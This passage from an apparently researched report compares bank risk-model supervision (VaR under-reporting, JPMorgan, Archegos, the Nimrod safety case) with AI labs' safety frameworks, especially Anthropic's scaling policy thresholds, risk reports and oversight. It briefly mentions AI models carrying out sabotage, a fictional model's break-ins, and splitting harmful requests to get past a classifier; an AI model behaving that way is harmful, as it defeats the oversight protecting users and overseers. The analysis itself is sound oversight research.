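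Even honest banks can have more exceptions in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues tested whether exceptions followed a loss of capital. They compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of events that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not extreme drop, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average. The effect was stronger when the bank's share price had done badly, which makes raising new capital harder, and when the financial system was under stress.

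The rules did penalize bad forecasts. A bank's capital for trading risk was at least three times its ten-day VaR, and the multiplier rose in steps from three to four as the bank went from four exceptions in a year (days when its loss exceeded its daily VaR) to ten. A bank that reports three-quarters of its true VaR can expect about ten exceptions in 250 trading days if its daily results follow a normal distribution. Its multiplier then rises to four, which brings its capital requirement back to three times its true VaR. But by then the bank may have held too little capital for up to a year, which may be long enough to make underreporting worthwhile.

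Begley and colleagues used the first step in this schedule to separate dishonest forecasts from poor ones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with five already faces much of this, so it has less reason to avoid another. Banks just over the line between four and five exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. Persistently poor models could also produce this jump, but the main result held when Begley and colleagues accounted for each bank's earlier exceptions.

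Sizova also found under-reporting, in a larger sample. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods for calculating VaR, which is one way under-reporting could happen. Supervisors allowed a range of methods, so a bank could reduce its reported VaR without breaking a rule. JPMorgan's change of a trading-risk model in 2012 is the best-known individual case.

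The official check on these models also had a weakness. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their VaR against profits that included fees, commissions and gains from trading within the day, none of which VaR covers. Including this income makes large daily losses rarer, so a model that understates risk can pass. It may also help explain why banks recorded so few exceptions in calm years.

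### What inspectors found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, made the most extensive inspection of internal models. Between 2016 and 2021, its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), they recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 30% of them serious. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using the models, but it restricted many of the models or required more cautious figures. Together, these measures and the model changes the ECB approved during the review added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that the models covered.

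That is far less than the 76% capital gap in the German study, but the two figures measure different things. The German study compared banks' estimates with actual defaults on unsecured company loans around the financial crisis. The ECB measured the effect of its own corrections across several kinds of risk in later years. It attributed some of the shortcomings to unclear rules and to differences in how national supervisors had read them, so a high number of shortcomings does not prove that banks were manipulating their estimates.

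In a separate part of the review, the ECB asked 55 banks how they governed and used their credit models. It listed 639 departures from the practice it expected, 132 of them in model use, more than in any other topic. Two-thirds of the banks left their regulatory estimates out of some internal processes where the ECB encourages their use. These gaps were mostly in collecting overdue debts and in systems that give early warning of trouble, so they do not show that banks ignored the estimates when approving loans. But several banks had no proper way to handle missing or out-of-date ratings, and rules on how far staff could override a rating were often incomplete or inadequate. Many also had no process to ensure that directors and senior managers understood the rating systems.

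The ECB's method and its response both suggest that it gave less priority to whether banks used their estimates than to the statistics behind them. Inspectors tested the models on site. They checked use mainly through documents, questionnaires and short visits, which can show that a bank has a policy of using its estimates but are less likely to show whether a rating ever changed a decision. The ECB sent all 55 banks letters with non-binding recommendations. It also issued 45 binding findings in this part of the review, but 32 of them concerned validation, the timetable for moving portfolios to internal models, and changes to models. The ECB said it could not demonstrate how much governance and use affected capital figures, but it understood them to matter less than banks' modelling choices.

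More distant supervision may have made banks' risk models less informative. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, compared banks that came under the ECB with banks that stayed under national supervisors. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same companies, and larger banks lost the favourable treatment that national supervisors had given them. But the banks' models also came to contain less information about their borrowers. A supervisor that insists on uniform methods can rule out well-informed judgements as well as convenient ones.

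### Too low but still informative

Other research finds that banks' risk estimates are informative. Using confidential regulatory data, Beyhaghi and Weitzner (2023) found in *Are Banks Informed?* that changes in the losses banks expected from individual borrowers predicted those borrowers' share prices, bond returns and earnings surprises in the next quarter. Bruno, Marino and Nocera found that financial analysts forecast a bank's earnings more accurately, and disagreed less, when the bank relied more on internal models. These results are compatible with the German ones, because a change in an estimate can be informative even if the estimate is too low.

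Banks also acted on the estimates. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, another study of the German register, found that lending responded more strongly to model PDs at banks that had adopted the internal approach than at other banks. The estimates therefore helped to govern lending in the sense used here, because a different PD would have led to a different amount of credit. Part of this effect came through the capital charge, since a low PD made a loan cheaper for the bank to fund as well as making the borrower look safer. The same study found that the model PDs at these banks understated defaults, so using the estimates did not make them accurate.

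Defenders of internal models argue that fixed risk weights are worse. Under the first Basel standards, from 1988, every ordinary company loan carried the same weight, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskiest borrowers. A model that ranks borrowers correctly reduces that incentive even if all its risk estimates are somewhat low. The table uses the German data for a rough comparison of the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending under the banks' reported default probabilities, actual default rates, and the fixed 100% weight that applied to unrated companies.

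| Reported PD | Capital at reported PDs | Capital at actual default rates | Capital at the fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €8.00 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €8.00 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €8.00 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €8.00 |

The models ranked the four groups correctly, which a single fixed weight cannot do. They also came much closer than the fixed weight to the right amount for the riskiest loans, but the fixed weight was closer for the other three groups. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less discretion could work better. The table also supports a compromise in which banks keep their models' ranking but regulators limit how low the resulting figures can go.

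### Limits and floors

The Basel Committee adopted that compromise in December 2017, when it completed the Basel III standards. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2021), the committee kept internal models for most lending but restricted them in the areas it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between banks.

Some rules limit what banks may model. For loans to other financial institutions and to companies with yearly revenue above €500 million, a bank can still estimate the PD but must use the regulator's LGD. These borrowers rarely default, so banks have little data on what they would recover. The ECB's inspectors found that some banks had based their LGDs on unrepresentative data or on no actual losses at all. The standards also ban internal models for shares that banks hold as investments.

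The Committee also ended the use of internal models for operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and similar events. The largest of these losses are rare and unlike one another, so a bank's past losses are a poor guide to the next one. The Committee replaced the models with a standard formula based mainly on the size of the bank's business. The formula also adjusts for the bank's past losses, but national regulators can switch that adjustment off.

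Other restrictions set minimum values for a bank's estimates. The lowest probability of default (PD) that a bank may use for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%, and the lowest loss given default (LGD) on most unsecured company loans under the advanced approach is now 25%. The PD minimum still allows large underestimates. A bank could report a PD of 0.05% when the true figure is 0.10% and still comply. In the safest group of German loans, the average reported PD was 0.06%, already above the new minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

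A trading standard that the Committee revised in 2019 includes a test that comes close to measuring use. A bank must compare the daily profits and losses implied by its risk model with those from the pricing systems its traders rely on. If the two diverge too far for a trading desk, that desk loses permission to use the model. This gives a statistical test of whether a bank keeps two sets of numbers, which is easier to apply than a judgement about an "essential role". The test works because trading desks produce new results every day.

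The output floor is the broadest restriction because it applies to the bank's total, whether or not anyone finds the fault in a particular estimate. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulator's standard weights, and must use a figure of at least 72.5% of the standard total. If its models give £50 billion and the standard weights give £100 billion, the bank must base its capital on £72.5 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, it needs £5.8 billion of capital, compared with £4 billion under its own models and £8 billion under the standard weights.

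Lowering its PDs further would not reduce this bank's capital requirement, and correcting them would not raise it until the modelled total passed £72.5 billion. The floor therefore removes the incentive for banks already below it to understate their risk further. A bank whose accurate total is £90 billion can still gain by understating it as £72.5 billion.

The floor also brings back part of the old problem with fixed weights. When the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, replacing a safe company loan with a risky one does not change the requirement if both have the same standard weight. Regulators accepted a requirement that was less sensitive to risk in order to limit the damage a bad model can do. A comparable rule for AI labs would require certain safeguards for every model above a given size, whatever the lab's own tests found.

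As of December 2026, the floor is not fully in force in any of the three main jurisdictions. Under the EU's 2024 revision of its banking rules, it started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and rises by stages to 72.5% in 2030. Temporary exceptions weaken it further. Under one, which lasts until the end of 2032, an EU bank may give an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation if the bank's own PD for that company is no higher than 0.5%. A low estimate can therefore still reduce the floor, which is meant to guard against such estimates. In the UK, the floor begins at 60% on 1 January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Neither the EU nor the UK yet uses the new test of trading models to set capital.

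The United States, by contrast, already requires its largest banks to meet the higher of two capital requirements, one based on standard weights and one based on their own models, so models cannot reduce their capital below the standard amount. In 2023 regulators proposed to end the use of internal models for credit risk. They withdrew that plan in March 2026 and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). At the start of December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to complete the rules by the end of the year (CFi.CN, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The March proposals would reduce large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version could have raised them by as much as 20%.

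## What happened when risk warnings or safety documents were overridden?

When banks systematically under-report risk, their estimates are too low before anyone has to act on them. Firms can also get a clear warning and carry on, as JPMorgan did in 2012 and Credit Suisse did in 2020 and 2021. Each lost more than $5 billion. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 after the people who prepared its safety case assumed it was safe and so never produced a warning.

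Investigators in all three cases had access to internal documents, so they could trace who knew what and when. The cases cannot show how often firms override a warning without harm, because inquiries follow disasters.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Some of its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Their positions were so large that other traders called one of them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed their trading in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

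The bank's main daily measure of risk was value at risk (VaR), in this case the loss it expected to exceed on one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received notices of the breach, and the bank's federal supervisor also learned of it. Dimon approved a limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Staff already expected a new model to cut the office's VaR by 44%.

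The new model took effect at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended without the traders having to sell anything. They then expanded the portfolio from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by late March, measured by the net face value of the contracts.

In JPMorgan's defence, it had begun work on the model in 2011, well before the breach, because it thought the old one overstated the risk. A bank should be free to correct a VaR figure that is too high. But the new model was badly built. Staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and the bank's own task force later found a formula that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated volatility. In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average VaR in the first quarter from $67 million to $129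 million.

VaR was one of five measures with limits or warning levels. Between January and April 2012 the office breached them more than 330 times, or about four times every working day. One large portfolio can breach several limits for weeks, so the count exaggerates the number of separate warnings, but it does show how ordinary breaches had become. By April the portfolio's sensitivity to changes in companies' borrowing costs was more than 1,000% over its limit. Staff argued that the measure was out of date, and the traders kept the positions.

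Around the beginning of March, another calculation, used for the bank's regulatory capital, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. The office's senior risk officer, Peter Weiland, dismissed the figures as "garbage". The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation estimated an extreme loss, not the most likely one. Still, Weiland had reason to find out why the figure had jumped before rejecting it.

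Ina Drew, the head of the office, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, when losses were already growing. The January VaR figure governed very little by the definition used here. The bank raised a limit for a few days because of it, but the traders would have held the same portfolio if the figure had been lower.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, a private firm, invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse sold it swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gain on a chosen share and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos only had to put down a deposit, called margin. If Archegos could not pay its losses, the bank would bear whatever the margin did not cover.

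Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Four directors then oversaw an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which drew on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found no evidence of fraud or ill intent by the bank's staff. The bank's systems had identified the danger, but its staff had not acted on it.

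Until 2019 Archegos put down an average margin of 20% on its swaps. It asked for a lower rate, and the bank agreed to 7.5% after calculating that Archegos's total margin would be almost three times the bank's exposure in a severe market fall. That analysis was reasonable at the time, when Archegos's swaps mostly bet on falling prices and offset its bets on rising prices elsewhere at the bank. By the end of February 2020 the swaps no longer offset those bets and the analysis was out of date, but the rate was still 7.5%.

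The margin was also fixed in dollars. Archegos put down $7.5 million on a $100 million position. If the shares doubled in price, the same $7.5 million covered only 3.75% of the $200 million. The bank had kept the right to demand more margin when Archegos's holding in any company passed set thresholds, above which it would be too large to sell quickly. Archegos regularly passed those thresholds, but the bank never used the right.

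Credit Suisse had two limits that should have forced a response. One applied to potential exposure, the most the bank expected, with 95% confidence, to lose if Archegos defaulted. The other applied to the loss in a simulated market fall. Archegos had never breached the potential exposure limit while its swap margins averaged 20%.

| Date | What the bank's measures showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
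| April 2020 | Potential exposure of more than ten times the $20 million limit | Credit risk staff asked the trading business whether it was comfortable with the margins, and it said yes |
| July 2020 | A simulated loss of $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Staff discussed a new way of setting margins and let the idea drop |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of just under $530 million | Credit risk staff agreed to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" simulation with a milder one, "Bad Week" |
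| September 2020 | A simulated loss of nearly twice the limit, even in a "Bad Week" | A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos and set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | A credit rating low enough to put Archegos in the bottom third of the bank's hedge fund clients | The bank raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million and the simulated loss limit to $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest swap client | The committee wanted Archegos on stricter margins within a couple of weeks, or else another $250 million |

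Staff had an excuse for ignoring potential exposure. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated the figure, and both teams that monitored it doubted the results. But the simulations also showed high exposure. The trading business defended the milder simulation by arguing that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. However, by January 2021 Archegos estimated that it would need between two weeks and a month to sell everything.

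Even the severe simulation probably understated the danger, because it applied the same shock across the market, whereas Archegos had bet on a handful of companies. In December 2020, Archegos's five largest positions were worth 175% of its net assets. Its bets against stock indexes would have gained value in a general market fall, but they could not protect the bank if only Archegos's largest holdings collapsed.

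From 11 to 19 March, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion in excess margin to Archegos, while Archegos ignored the bank's proposal for stricter terms. Shares in ViacomCBS and Tencent Music fell sharply in the week of 22 March, and Archegos ran out of cash and defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse later removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, as Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reported.

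### What the risk staff could enforce

Two teams at Credit Suisse monitored Archegos. Credit Risk Management, which was independent of the trading business, rated clients and set their limits. Prime Services Risk worked inside the business, set the margins and dealt with the client. Credit Risk Management could therefore establish that Archegos was over its limit, but it had to persuade the business to collect more money.

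The business did not want to lose Archegos, which had other banks to choose from. In February 2020 a manager who had spent several years selling the bank's services to Archegos became head of the business's risk team. That summer the credit analyst responsible for Archegos complained to his supervisor that a salesman was running the team and that the colleagues he had trusted to push back had left. The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk adequately. When the two raised this with the team, the team told them it was making progress.

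In February 2021 the credit risk staff proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and asked for $750 million. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which was spare margin it already held at the bank.

The same month, software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps were subject to the rules already applied to its ordinary share trading. The head of the business's risk team had an analyst design looser rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk staff about the $3 billion figure. The $250 million fallback the committee settled on in March was a twelfth of the $3 billion.

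The credit risk staff had some power. The business needed their agreement to use the milder simulation, and they gave it. They twice supported temporarily raising the simulated loss that one of the bank's UK companies could accept, warning that a sudden margin increase could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". They recommended the higher limits in 2021. From February, both teams had to approve payments to Archegos, and both approved all $2.4 billion, although the bank may have had little legal ground to hold back a client's spare margin.

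In autumn 2020 the swap traders repeatedly refused to deal in certain shares with Archegos at the existing margins. Junior credit staff also kept warning that the margins were too low, but their managers didn't back them with any urgency. The investigators blamed credit risk managers for failing to impose deadlines, which suggests they thought the managers had authority they did not use.

Nobody at the top of the bank formally decided to accept the risk. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March, two days before the default. The bank's own board commissioned the inquiry, so its account of how little senior executives were told deserves some caution. If that account is right, there was never a single override that someone could have challenged, because middle managers made a long series of small allowances,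 each time assuming that a fuller solution was on its way.

The committee that discussed Archegos was a response to an earlier failure. In March 2020 another fund, Malachite, had defaulted after its exposures far exceeded the same kinds of limit, and the bank had lost $214 million. The board demanded an investigation, and the bank set up the committee to review clients who brought large risks and little revenue. Archegos was on the agenda of its first meeting, in September. The committee asked the credit risk staff to report any changes and return to the subject at some later meeting. That meeting took place nearly six months later.

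Enforcing the limits would probably have saved Credit Suisse most of the money it lost on Archegos. An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of the loss. If Archegos had refused to pay and moved its trades to another bank, Credit Suisse would have lost the client's fees but avoided the default.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in flight over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The fire broke through the pressurised hull within a minute. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft was lost and all 14 people on board died.

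The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Pennington noted in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked in the Ministry of Defence's own buildings with some of its staff. Pennington still thought that Haddon-Cave's conclusions and readiness to name individuals left no doubt about his independence. WiredGov reported that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised and accepted that the ministry had failed in its duty.

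Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely escaped during the refuelling and touched a duct carrying air at up to 400°C. The duct and the fuel system had been close together for decades. The ministry could have found the problem between 2002 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the whole Nimrod fleet. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work with the ministry's Nimrod team, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

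The safety case led the ministry to believe that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. It listed the danger of fire in the compartment where the accident probably began, but rated it improbable. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team didn't read the reports closely enough to notice, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, but nobody went back to check whether the safety case's assessment of such failures was correct.

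Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced much of the failure to a belief among the people involved that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because they did not presume it unsafe, as a safety case should, finishing the document came to matter more to them than looking for hazards.

Thirty years of flying without a fatal fire was evidence that such fires were uncommon, but it was given too much weight. It didn't establish that they were as rare as a military aircraft requires, or that they would stay rare as the pipes aged and crews refueled in the air more often. A flying record also provides the least evidence about dangers that no crew has yet met, which are the ones that most need a safety case.

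Unlike the two banks, the ministry had no adverse result to override. If the engineers had assessed the compartment correctly, the ministry could have changed the aircraft or stopped refuelling it in flight. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. It did influence the decision to keep the fleet flying, by reassuring the people responsible, but its writers were never likely to find the aircraft unsafe.

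### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the problem is partly the method. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, confirmation bias will lead them to look for evidence that it is and to examine contrary evidence less willingly. Even honest engineers can miss an important hazard this way.

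An outside reviewer may not correct the error, because the reviewer receives a finished argument and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A hazard that the writers never thought of does not appear in any of the steps. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, by working out how accidents could happen and then changing the design to prevent them, starting at the beginning of a project, when the design is still easy to change. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases made systems safer than other kinds of regulation did.

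People who work with safety cases accept much of the diagnosis. Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for them, had listed similar faults in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). One was the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write to excuse a design they can no longer change. Kelly proposed improving safety cases by having engineers begin them alongside the design and revise the design where the case is weak.

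In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe a method in which people writing a safety case record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and must answer each one or admit that it still stands. For the fictional model Harrier, the claim might be that a classifier blocks hacking requests. A defeater would be that users could split one request into 20 harmless-looking pieces. The developer would then have to test that possibility, and a reader could see whether it had.

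Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risk instead of asserting safety. He also wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and he wanted the people who operate the equipment to do more of the writing, since they know how they actually use it.

The Nimrod case gives each side some support. The engineers' belief that the aircraft was safe closely fits Leveson's account. But they were also careless in their hazard analysis, the kind of work she prefers. People who expect to find no hazards can search for them as half-heartedly as they argue for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby's method has a similar limit, because authors who want to finish can leave out doubts they don't know how to answer.

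Much therefore depends on whether someone involved gains by finding a fault. The red team that Buhl, Hilton and colleagues propose for AI safety cases would have the job of looking for faults. QinetiQ had a similar role on the Nimrod but went along with the others, so a separate reviewer also needs enough time to do the work and the freedom to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

### Different failures need different remedies

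Both banks changed a measure when it was over its limit, and both had arguments for the new one, so an outsider would find it hard to prove bad faith from the change alone. JPMorgan could have used a simple safeguard. Its new model halved the office's VaR on the same positions, so the bank could have halved the limits too until it understood the difference. The breach would have remained, and the traders would have had to reduce the portfolio or openly ask to take more risk. Some AI labs have also revised their rules as their models approached a threshold. A lab could adopt a similar safeguard by applying the old rule to any model it had already begun to test.

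Scaling the limit would have done little at Credit Suisse, where Archegos was still in breach after the change to a milder simulation. Staff had grown used to breaches. When a client is over its limit almost every week, managers have no reason to act on another breach, even if the danger has doubled since the last one. The original potential exposure limit of $20 million may have been unrealistically small for a client with $9.5 billion of positions, but then the bank should have either raised it before the positions grew or turned the business away. After the default, Credit Suisse introduced strict deadlines for correcting breaches. With a deadline, a manager has to either reduce the risk or personally approve an extension.

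A deadline only works if someone can enforce it. The Archegos analyst could write to his supervisor, and the supervisor could raise the matter with the business, but neither could stop a trade. Their superiors had more authority and used it mainly to approve exceptions. At Credit Suisse, the risk could keep growing unless someone acted to stop it. A bank could instead automatically block new trades with a client over its limit unless a senior risk manager approves them.

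None of these remedies would have helped with the Nimrod. The engineers had worked backwards from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, so the ministry had no breach to correct and no warning for a risk officer to enforce. A strict rule against flying without an approved safety case would not have grounded XV230, because it had one. Before anyone promised that the aircraft was safe, the ministry needed someone to look for ways it could catch fire.

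## What do AI labs' own policies say must follow from an evaluation?

JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had limits that required a response, but their managers found ways to avoid responding. An AI lab's safety framework may not require much of a response. It can require the lab to act on a bad result by adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping training, or it can require the lab only to publish an analysis of the result.

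In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It now promises mainly to publish its reasoning, and it must delay only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI still promises to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high, and to halt development at its highest level of danger. At both companies, executives decide whether these promises apply to a model.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

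Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under these commitments, a test result could govern both training and release.

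Anthropic loosened its testing rules before it changed the promise. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy replaced a fixed set of tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Version 2.0 also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin for further scaling.

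Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had recently fallen short of some of these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Loosening a rule after a few small breaches is consistent with honest learning, but the record would look much the same if a lab had changed its rules to suit itself.

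Anthropic made two narrower changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built a model at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model's files. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many people getting round the safeguards, not from theft. Eight days after the May change, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

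Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

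Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and its own safeguards, and publish the findings. It says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

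Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a "roadmap" and grades its own progress toward them, but it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will try to avoid weakening goals simply because it cannot meet them.

### What a result obliges Anthropic to do now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

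- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- A model has enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models can automate, or dramatically accelerate, AI research.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. If the fictional model Harrier belonged to Anthropic, its nine break-ins would trigger no specific duty under the policy. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview even though no threshold required it to.

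For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which include classifiers, access controls and measures against theft. For new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use, although it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard at that point. For sabotage, it mainly promises to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports.

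Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers released models and any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic does not have to publish a risk report when it releases a model, so its fullest assessment of that model can appear months after customers start using it.

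Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between risk reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish, however long staff have already been using the model, so the model may do weeks of work before outsiders learn of the risk. The next risk report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

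Specialists at the company draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any resulting plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

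Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. A lab that relies on it argues, in effect, that the world is already in danger and its own model makes little difference. If marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must themselves approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to seek regulation.

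Requiring more signatures for this argument makes sense, because any lab can make it about any other lab. But the policy does not define a "major" part, and executives who justified the same decision by its benefits would not need the extra approval. Every risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy sets no limit on how much risk the benefits can justify.

Safeguards described in a risk report are only partly binding. Anthropic must either keep to them or report noteworthy departures, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes how the company reviews models before internal use, a step the policy does not require. Anthropic could drop that review without amending the policy, although it would probably have to disclose the change.

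### Thresholds that move

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some revisions tightened the policy, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Others loosened it or did both. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other cleared staff a lightly redacted version.

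In February, the threshold for new weapons applied to those far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to weapons of comparable destructiveness, but a model must also be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists through the whole process of designing and using the weapon. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. More also depends on it, because it defines what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model. In February the company planned to apply it to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace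 of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. It measures the doubling against both the pace it would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much to the research.

The doubling applies to the overall pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its old speed. The tools would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold. It argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to catch. This is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the company's research before this part of the threshold required anything.

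Anthropic can also act when no rule requires it to. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company was pausing general releases of new advanced models. The policy's web page, updated two days later, still listed the July version. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, the executives who decided on the pause can end it for any reason.

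### OpenAI's two levels of danger

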